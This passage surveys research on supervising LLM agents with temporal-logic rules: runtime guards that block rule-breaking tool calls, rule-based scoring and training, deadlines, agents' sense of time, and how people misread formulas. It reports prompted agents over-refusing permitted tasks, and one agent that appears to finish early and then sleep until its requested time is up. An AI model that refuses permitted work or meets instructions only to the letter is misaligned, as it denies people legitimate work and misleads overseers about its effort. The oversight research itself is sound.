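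Putting the rules in the prompt is much simpler, but *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* gives good evidence that agents then complete fewer permitted tasks than they do with a guard that checks formulas. Across seven customer-service domains, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 91% of permitted tasks and correctly held back on 32% of forbidden ones. With the procedure in the prompt, the agent refused too much, and these figures became 64% and 94%. With the guard, they were 90% and 98%. The gap grew with the number of rules. On tasks with at least ten rules, the prompted agent completed only 18% of permitted tasks, while the guarded agent stayed at 77% or above.

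Agent-C's language has no operator for clock time. It can require a notice after a deletion, but not within ten minutes.

### Scoring and training agents with rules

A guard gives a yes or no to each call, but a team that wants to compare or train agents needs a score. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, give each rule a weight and compute

score = 1 − (weight of broken rules / weight of all rules).

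The experiments covered seven models and 12 kinds of workflow, such as looping until a total reaches a target or processing every item in a list. The tools do simple arithmetic and have names like "tool_a", so a model cannot guess the procedure from the names. For each task, a program carries out the procedure correctly, and rules are generated from the log of that run. The rules cover which branch the agent takes, how many tool calls it makes, what arguments it uses, and the order of both the whole sequence and pairs of calls.

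Every model did worst on checks of the order of the whole sequence, passing between 11% and 69% of them, compared with 86% to 98% of checks on the number of calls. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94% of its runs but passed only 15% of the full-order checks, so testing only its answers would have missed nearly all of these ordering errors.

This is the best evidence so far that agents often get the order wrong even when they choose the right tools, but it probably overstates the resulting harm. One misplaced call can break both a full-order rule and a pair rule. Elkoussy and Perez also suspect that many violations come from models issuing several calls at once when the procedure requires them one by one. Because the rules come from one correct log, they may penalise harmless changes of order, like the swap in run V.

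They then used the rules to guard the agents, with either a lenient or a strict guard. The lenient guard blocks a call that breaks a rule and warns the agent, but lets the call through if the agent immediately repeats it unchanged. The strict guard ends the run after three violations of the same rule. The average score across the seven models was 0.76 without a guard, 0.85 with the lenient guard and 0.75 with the strict one. The lenient guard helped five models and slightly hurt two that had scored well without it. Ending a run takes away the agent's chance to recover, and in a real system it could also leave a transaction half finished.

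Elkoussy and Perez trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, using rewards on 300 simple tasks. On the full benchmark, its accuracy rose from 13% to 57% and its rule score from 0.56 to 0.78, while its average number of tool calls fell from 50 to 9. On 39 tasks with two patterns absent from training, accuracy rose from 8% to 46%. The rule score made up only half of the reward, with a quarter from correct answers and a quarter from similarity to the correct log. Without a version trained on each part alone, it is unclear how much the rules contributed.

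AgentLTL and Agent-C both have a rule called Before, but they define it differently, so a rule copied from one to the other can give a different result. In AgentLTL, Before(approve, delete) lists the earlier event first, compares only the first occurrence of each, and fails if either never happens. An agent that is refused approval and never deletes would therefore fail in AgentLTL but pass in Agent-C. AgentLTL can also require one call within a given number of steps of another. This limit counts steps rather than elapsed time, and Run Z would pass even if it were one step. Elkoussy and Perez say their current rules do not cover timing.

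### Late work and what it is worth

A notice sent at 17:01 and one sent the next morning both violate the formula for the 17:00 deadline equally. That suits a hard deadline, after which the work has no value. With a soft deadline, late work loses value gradually. If the staff notice is worth 1 until 17:00 and loses a thirtieth of that for every minute afterwards, run Y's notice at 17:06 is still worth 0.8. Nobody can tell from the log which kind of deadline applies, so people have to say what a late notice is worth. Matching questions are one way to ask them.

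Under a hard deadline, it is tempting to report how often an agent is on time and how good its work is, then multiply the two. Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026), in *Late but Valuable*, show why this can mislead. Suppose an agent finishes half its work on time, and the value of its work averages 0.2. Multiplying predicts 0.1 per task. But if the late work is worth 0.35 and the punctual work 0.05, the agent delivers only 0.025. The error is

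p × (1 − p) × (value of late work − value of punctual work),

where p is the share on time. Here it is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.075.

They found this pattern when Claude Haiku 5.5 decided whether to accept or reject simulated laboratory samples. If an answer took more than 2.1 seconds, the system rejected the sample automatically. Across 1,200 decisions in which the model could reason first, its late answers would have been worth about 0.25 more than an automatic rejection, while its on-time answers were worth about 0.05 more. The model reasoned longest on cases where its answer differed most in value from the automatic rejection, and the system discarded those answers because they were late. In a repeat with 300 new decisions, multiplying again overstated the benefit of reasoning.

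The remedy is to score what each run delivered by the deadline and then average the scores. If the deadline is soft, late work counts at its reduced value. Teams should also record what late work would have been worth, because that shows whether extending the deadline would help.

### Whether agents can keep track of time

A deadline rule is of limited use if the agent cannot tell that time is running out. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to work on 222 tasks for set periods, from about one minute to 60 hours. The agents could check a clock, and nothing forced them to stop at the requested time.

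| Agent | Runs within 5% of the requested time | Typical miss | Increase in working time when asked for 16 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 1.2 times | 12.1 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 1.8 times | 5.0 times |
| Fable 5.1 | 4% | 2.9 times | 1.9 times |

Fable 5.1 mostly took as long as the task needed, so it overran short time requests and stopped early on long ones. Astra kept to the requested time well, but in 14 of 49 punctual runs on practical tasks, it appeared to finish early and then slept until the time was up. An instruction like "work for an hour" literally measures elapsed time, so an agent can satisfy it by sleeping after it finishes. This is a reason not to use duration as a goal in itself.

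To meet a deadline, an agent also has to predict how long the work will take. All three agents were worse at this than Astra was at following a set time. Their forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8, and most were too long. They could easily estimate how long finished work had taken if the log contained timestamps. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko removed the time cues, Sol's typical error grew from a factor of 1.07 to 5.4, and the other two agents' errors reached about 2.6. The agents seem to rely on their logs to tell the time and have no separate sense of it.

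*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) distinguishes a poor sense of time from a lack of negotiating skill. Two copies of the chat version of GPT-5.1 negotiated a job offer under a limit of four to six minutes, and each message used up the time it would take to say aloud. The agents reached a deal in 4% of 300 negotiations when they learned the limit only at the start, and in 32% when each message also showed the seconds left. With a limit of five to nine turns instead of a clock, they reached a deal at least 98% of the time.

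The agents with a clock averaged 6.7 messages per negotiation, and five were enough to reach a deal under the turn limit. They exchanged enough messages to agree but did not act as though time was short. Simply reminding them at every turn that the deadline was approaching worked even better than the countdown, so not knowing how many seconds were left was only part of the problem.

Follow-up tests in May 2026 showed that no single fix works for every model. Telling GPT-5.1 to estimate the remaining time raised its deal rate from 2% to 36%, more than the 24% it reached with a countdown. The same instruction lowered GPT-5-mini's rate from 16% to 14%. These models are no longer current, and AgentTime shows how much newer ones differ. A team should therefore show the agent the remaining time at each step and test whether this changes what it does.

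### What written rules cost

A program can check only events explicitly recorded in the log. Kekatos and colleagues searched for explicit approvals in three sets of recorded agent runs and found them in none of 6,899 runs, 6 of 483 and 2 of 571. On the largest set, rules requiring approval for risky actions flagged 70% of the successful attacks but also 29% of the harmless runs. Because that set's logs contained no approvals, the rules flagged every action that looked risky.

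The approvals may appear in messages instead of tool calls. Of 1,980 tau-bench runs, 52.5% contained a message in which the customer gave permission before the agent changed anything, but no tool recorded it. Kamath and colleagues solved this by adding a tool that only logs the customer's confirmation. Guessing events from tool names is risky. The first version of Kekatos and colleagues' program looked for "ack", short for "acknowledge", and so mistook tools with "Slack" in their names for approvals. They recommend that every log entry include a timestamp, an approval number, and the state before and after the action, among other fields.

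Elkoussy and Perez expect that experts in each field will have to write the rules, and they did not study how people make mistakes when writing them. A language model can do much of the drafting. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate the retail policy into Agent-C's language, and Qwen3-8B did exactly as well with those rules as with the handwritten ones. But this result covers only one policy, and a person still has to check the translated rules, which is difficult because people misread even short formulas.

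Rules can also contradict each other. If one department requires the agent to notify staff before any deletion and another forbids notifying them until the deletion is complete, no run that deletes anything can satisfy both. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* describes a check that finds such conflicts before the agent starts work.

Reasonable exceptions are the hardest problem to foresee. If a customer has a legal right to have a record deleted today and the manager is on leave, a guard that enforces ¬d W m will block the deletion and cause the company to break the law. The company can amend the rule to ¬d W (m ∨ e), where ∨ means "or" and e is approval by a deputy, but only after someone has thought of the case. A lenient guard that lets a repeated call through would allow the exception, but it would also let an agent make a mistake by repeating the call. For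 an action that nobody can undo, it is safer for the guard to refuse and pass the decision to a person, though that person may answer too late.

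## Checking written rules with people and adjusting them

A guard enforces a rule as written, which is not always what its author meant, so someone has to check each rule before a company relies on it. Reading the formula is an unreliable check because experiments show that people often misread formulas, including people who work with temporal logic. They do better when they judge a single trace.

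### How people misread short formulas

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, collected mistakes about linear temporal logic in four rounds over two years. In the first round, 90 students in a logic course wrote questions and answered one another's, which showed where people went wrong. Greenman and colleagues turned the most revealing questions into a test for 57 students in the next year's course and 29 researchers who had seen the logic before. In the last round, 11 more students took a similar test while explaining their reasoning aloud.

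The questions were about simple systems, such as a panel with a red, a green and a blue light. The table gives the share of wrong answers on each task. The first row comes from adding up the misconceptions Greenman and colleagues counted, so it may miss a few other errors.

| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students, aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether a trace satisfies a formula | 12% | 3% | 14% |
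| Put a formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Put an English sentence into a formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

Each task used different questions, so the rows are not strictly comparable. Still, people made by far the most errors when writing formulas, the task a company cannot avoid.

The next table illustrates the main mistakes using the customer-table job, where b, q, m, d and n again stand for the backup, request, approval, deletion and notice.

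| Mistake | What the author means | What the author writes or reads | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out "always" | Every deletion leads to a notice | d → F n | The rule covers only the first step, so any run that starts with a backup passes |
| Leaving out "eventually" | The agent sends a notice | n | The notice has to be the first step |
| Adding an operator | No deletion before approval | (G ¬d) W m | Deletion is forbidden even after approval, unless approval is the first step |
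| Choosing the wrong moment | Deletion is the next step after approval | F(m ∧ d) | Approval and deletion have to happen in the same step |
| Confusing the two kinds of "until" | No deletion before approval | ¬d U m | A run fails if the manager refuses and the agent deletes nothing |
| Reading "until" as a switch | No deletion before approval | ¬d U m, read as "then delete at once" | The reader rejects run W, where deletion comes five minutes after approval |

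Leaving out "always" was the most common error when people wrote formulas. Half of the 57 students and 9 of the last 11 confused the two kinds of "until". It is natural in English to read "until" as a switch, since "the light is on until noon" suggests that the light then goes off. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) uses the two readings of "until" to introduce the problem.

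Researchers and students also made the same mistake about "eventually". One researcher's formula for "the red light is on in exactly one state" amounted to "eventually, the light is on and then stays off". That formula also accepts a light that flashes ten times before going off for good. The researcher seems to have taken "eventually" to mean "the first time". Three other answers from researchers suggest the same reading, and 15 students made the same error.

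Some errors came from the notation. One tool calls the "next" operator "after", and several students used it to join two events, as in ordinary English. Greenman and colleagues renamed it "next_state", which seemed to help. Other answers were reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. "Blue will turn on" can mean that the light is on at some point or that it changes from off to on.

Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, report the same pattern in later tests. Among 24 people, mostly attendees of a symposium on temporal logic in AI, 8% of the answers about traces were wrong, compared with 34% of the formulas. Beginners in an engineering course got 20% of the trace answers and 63% of the formulas wrong.

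### Judging whether a rule is safe

A manager who approves a rule has a harder task than deciding whether one trace satisfies it, because they have to consider every run the rule permits. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested this with 62 people, most with little or no background in formal methods. Participants saw a game of capture the flag on a grid and a rule in signal temporal logic for the blue team's movements. They had to say whether every plan that satisfied the rule would win. If not, they had to say whether no plan could satisfy the rule or some permitted plan could lose.

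On average, people got 13.6 of 30 cases right, or 45%. Half the rules were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have averaged about 50%. Participants did fairly well on valid rules, but on rules that allowed a loss they were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suspect that people stopped looking once they found one winning plan, although finding the fault required them to keep looking for a losing one.

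Siu and colleagues reanalysed the trace answers from *Little Tricky Logic* and found a similar bias. People had more trouble recognising when a trace broke a formula than when it satisfied one.

The 13 participants familiar with formal methods were very confident, and about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Across all participants, familiarity correlated only weakly with accuracy (0.28). A company should therefore not treat an expert's confidence as evidence that the expert is right.

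Each rule appeared as a formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree. Participants preferred the text, but the format made no significant difference to accuracy. The difficulty seems to lie at least as much in imagining what a rule permits as in reading symbols. However, participants were new to the game, and a manager who knows the company's procedures might do better.

Siu and colleagues also searched for papers that called temporal logic easy for people to interpret. They found 25, and none had tested this claim on anyone but its own authors. Siu and colleagues suggest three improvements: letting people choose between several rules instead of approving one, showing example runs beside each rule, and training people to look for violations, as auditors do.

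*A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes the LTL Tutor, a teaching tool that combines examples with practice. The tutor starts from a correct formula and creates wrong options by applying known mistakes, such as dropping an "always". If a user picks a wrong formula, the tutor shows a trace that exposes how it differs from the correct one. After five errors, it also explains the user's most likely misconception.

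By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 of the tutor's questions, 23% of them incorrectly. A missing "always" was again the most common error. These figures show what people find difficult. To learn whether practice helps, the team would need to compare users with similar people who had not used the tutor, ideally on rules from their own work.

### One approval, two deletions

As it stands, the rule ¬d W m lets a single approval cover every later deletion. Suppose the manager approves the deletion of records older than five years at 16:40, and the agent deletes them at 16:45. At 16:48, the agent also deletes the records older than three years. The rule accepts this run. The shortest trace that reveals the error is

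m, d, d.

The corrected rule starts again after each deletion:

(¬d W m) ∧ G(d → X_w(¬d W m)).

X_w, or "weak next", means that if there is another step, the statement is true there. With the ordinary X, a run that ended with a deletion would fail because it has no next step. In the trace above, the first deletion restarts the rule, and the second breaks it because there has been no new approval. The trace m, d, m, d passes.

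But the new rule also rejects the trace m, m, d, d, in which the manager approves two deletions and the agent then carries out both. A company that wants to allow this must instead require that deletions never outnumber earlier approvals. Linear temporal logic cannot express this requirement without a fixed limit on the count, but a program with a counter can check it easily.

| Trace | First approval permits everything | Rule restarts after each deletion | Deletions never outnumber approvals |
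|---|---|---|---|
| m, d | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| d, m | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| m, d, d | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| m, d, m, d | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| m, m, d, d | Accept | Reject | Accept |

The manager can choose between these rules without reading a formula. Judging the traces m, d, d and m, m, d, d is enough. The other three traces don't distinguish the rules, but the manager's verdicts on them can show whether the manager is paying attention.

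Even the counting rule would let the agent use an approval for one table to delete another. The safest fix is to number each approval, list the records it covers, and require each deletion to cite an unused approval number.

### Letting a program choose the traces

Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, automate the search for such questions. Their program lists every formula up to a certain size that fits the traces a teacher has accepted or rejected so far. It takes one as its current guess, picks another, and looks for a trace on which the two disagree. The teacher accepts or rejects that trace, which eliminates one of the two and every other formula that misclassifies the trace. If no such trace exists, the two formulas are equivalent, and the program drops the second without asking the teacher.

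One of their examples closely resembles the second deletion. A robot must deliver each object before picking up another. The formula "every pickup leads to a later delivery" doesn't require the delivery to come before the next pickup. The trace "pickup, pickup, deliver" reveals this omission because it satisfies the formula but breaks the rule.

The program found all 36 target rules in Roy and Huang's tests, provided it kept going until no remaining formula differed from its guess. When any sequence of events was allowed, it needed 16.2 labelled traces on average, including 10 initial ones. But it sometimes had to consider over five million formulas. In four simulated environments, where it used only traces that could occur, it needed 12.5 labelled traces on average. For the customer table, the same restriction would exclude runs in which the manager approves a request that the agent never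 sent.

Random traces are a poor substitute for deliberately chosen ones. A version of the program that asked fewer questions compared its guess with only three rival rules at a time and sometimes stopped with a wrong rule. In the simulated environments, 60 random runs exposed 3 of 135 such errors. Most of the wrong rules differed from the right one only in rare runs, but an agent could still delete the wrong table in one of those runs.

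Roy and Huang's teacher was a program that never made mistakes. People make mistakes, and one wrong label can permanently eliminate the right formula. If a person judges each trace correctly 95% of the time, the chance of 16 correct labels in a row is 0.95¹⁶, or 44%. Taking the majority vote of three such people raises this to about 89% if their errors are independent. Voting does not help if all three misunderstand the task in the same way. A project could also discard a formula only after at least two labels count against it.

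The program can also ask in words what is wrong with a trace, such as whether something is missing or out of order. Using the answers to narrow the search reduced the number of labels needed by up to 16% when the answers were correct, but when they were wrong, the program found the right rule in only 54% to 74% of runs. Wrong answers did no harm when the program used them only to decide which rival rule to test next. A project should likewise use raters' comments to choose the next question, not to discard a rule.

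### A procedure for people

A team can use the same idea with a handful of candidate rules and no special learning program. The candidates should include the rule as written, versions with common mistakes, and any alternative a colleague proposes. Software can remove duplicates and find the shortest trace that separates each remaining pair.

The team then turns each trace into a readable log with names and clock times, since "m, d, d" means little to a manager. Raters read the log without seeing the rules and say whether the agent's behaviour was acceptable. They should also point to the first step that should not have happened, if there is one, because a yes-or-no question alone may encourage approval. The set of logs should include some clearly good and some clearly bad runs.

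If raters disagree about the trace m, m, d, d, they may understand it equally well but want different policies. A majority vote cannot settle that, so the person responsible for the records has to decide. The team should then keep the trace as a test for later versions of the rule.

Time limits work similarly, although Roy and Huang's logic doesn't represent clock time. A notice sent after 15 minutes breaks the rule "within 10 minutes" but satisfies "within 20 minutes". If the limit is a whole number of minutes from 1 to 60, asking about the middle of the remaining range each time finds it in at most six answers. But people's limits are rarely that exact, and each question may influence the next, so the team should also ask other raters about values near the boundary.

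This procedure can only choose among the rules on the list. If nobody has considered that a manager might withdraw an approval, no trace will contain a withdrawal. So the team should also ask raters to describe a run that follows the rule but that they would reject. This makes raters search for failures, which Siu and colleagues' participants apparently did not do enough.

### Translating English with a language model

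A language model can quickly draft candidate rules, but the main danger is that it writes a well-formed formula with the wrong meaning. *Syntax is easy, semantics is hard* (Danso et al., 2026) evaluates language models' translations of rules into formulas. For agent policies, Kamath and colleagues' result is encouraging because their automatic translation worked as well as handwritten rules, but it covers only one retail policy. Even if a model gets each rule right 95% of the time, it will get all the rules in a 20-rule policy right only 36% of the time, assuming its errors are independent.

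Researchers are still changing how models translate English into signal temporal logic. *ReasonSTL* (2026), for example, gives a model extra tools for the task. How a team checks the output matters more to a company than which model wrote it.

A program can check whether two formulas mean the same thing by testing whether they accept exactly the same traces, which is how Greenman and colleagues marked most students' answers. Comparing the formulas' text is a poor check because equivalent formulas, such as ¬d W m and G(d → O m), can look different. The test works for a benchmark with known solutions, but a company with a new policy has no correct formula to compare with.

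A program can detect some errors without a person's help by looking for a run that satisfies the formula and a run that breaks it. If no run satisfies it, the rule is contradictory. If every realistic run satisfies it, as with d → F n when runs start with a backup, the rule is useless.

A formula can pass both tests and still be wrong, so the team should ask for several translations and have people judge traces on which they disagree. Roy and Huang describe a similar approach for robots by Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar (2020). That system drew up candidate rules from a description and an example trace, then asked users about behaviour on which the candidates differed. Roy and Huang point out that a short list of candidates may not include the right rule.

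Translating the formula back into English adds little protection. The second translation can also be wrong, and Siu and colleagues' participants were no more accurate with English text. In the LTL Tutor, Prasad and colleagues use fixed sentence patterns instead of language models because a wrong translation would mislead learners. These patterns are reliable but can produce sentences that hardly anyone would understand.

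### Adding people's preferences to a rule

Two runs may both satisfy a correct rule, such as meeting a deadline, but people may still prefer one of them. The methods in the table learn such preferences, or the rule itself, from data.

| Method | Fixed in advance | Learned | Data in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted formula | The whole rule | How much each part and moment counts | Invented preferences for robot routes, and real Formula 1 results |
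| Preference automaton | The possible events | The goals and their ranking | Comparisons generated by a program |
| Formula from demonstrations | The number of basic conditions and how the system moves | The conditions, how they combine, and what the demonstrator tries to minimise | Successful runs of robot-arm and quadrotor tasks |

In Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025), in *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, an expert writes the formula and the program learns the weights. For a rule with two parts joined by "and", the score of a run is

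min(w₁ × r₁, w₂ × r₂),

where r₁ and r₂ are the margins by which the run satisfies each part, and w₁ and w₂ are positive weights. Suppose the agent must request approval within 15 minutes of the backup and send the notice by 17:00. Run A has 12 minutes to spare on the request and 4 on the notice. Run B has 3 and 15. With equal weights of 1, A scores 4 and B scores 3. With weights of 2 and 0.5, A scores 2 and B scores 6. The lower weight makes the notice more likely to decide the score, so B now wins.

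A positive weight cannot turn a negative margin into a positive one, so a run whose notice is six minutes late always scores below any run that follows the rule, whatever people prefer. A reward model that simply adds up its terms does not guarantee this, because a large enough bonus can outweigh a violation. But the guarantee covers only what the formula forbids. If the formula lets one approval cover two deletions, the learned weights may favour a run that deletes twice on one approval.

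Karagulle and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated robot that had to visit two areas and avoid a third. They generated five pairs of routes and invented a preference for each pair. When they reversed one preference or all five, the robot took a different route. The test showed that the method responds to its data, but it did not measure how consistently people would choose.

For Formula 1, they learned weights from the races at Monza in 2021, 2022 and 2024, then used them to rank the drivers in the 2025 race. The formula covered starting position, lap times, pit stops, the gap to the car in front and the share of the race completed. Among drivers who finished, it put 81.7% of pairs in the right order, no better than the 82.5% average for weights found by random search. Among all drivers, it scored 85.3% and random search averaged 78.8%, but the random-search results varied widely.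 Without lap times, the method's accuracy on all drivers fell to 64.7%, so an expert's choice of what to include can matter more than the exact weights. These tests compared the rankings with real race results, not with people's opinions.

The method in *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rahmani and Fu, 2025) needs less information in advance. It starts with only the set of events that can occur. From comparisons of event sequences, it builds an automaton whose states record the relevant history, along with a ranking of the possible results. It can therefore learn that order matters. In the paper's example, a robot bee pollinates tulips, daisies and orchids, and its supervisor most prefers runs that start with tulips and go on to another flower.

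The supervisor can also call two runs incomparable, which is different from calling them equally good. Rating forms could usefully offer both answers. Someone comparing a late notice with a missing department may have no preference because the faults seem equally bad, or because they cannot be weighed against each other.

The method needs a lot of consistent data. With 200 random sequences, each compared with half of the others, it recovered the correct automaton in 9 of 10 trials. That is about 10,000 comparisons, which would take a person about 42 hours at 15 seconds each. The comparisons in these trials came from a program that made no errors. Rahmani and Fu plan a version that chooses its own questions, which should considerably reduce the number of comparisons needed.

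*Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) describes a method for inferring rules from demonstrations, without comparisons or examples of failure. The method assumes that a demonstrator tries to be efficient, so a detour suggests that a rule required it. If a robot barista always fills the cup before picking it up, though another order would be quicker, filling it first is probably required. Under certain assumptions, the method finds the shortest formula that fits the demonstrations.

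The same reasoning could be used to extract rules from an agent's successful logs. In run W, the agent waits eight minutes for approval when it could have deleted the records at once, which suggests that approval is required. The run ends at the same time whether the agent asks before or after the backup, so that order is not evidence of a rule. Run Z would be misleading, because its agent waits 40 minutes for no reason. The method tolerates some inefficiency, but if many logs contain the same idle wait, it could produce a rule that requires waiting. A person should therefore check any rule learned this way against a run that skips the wait.
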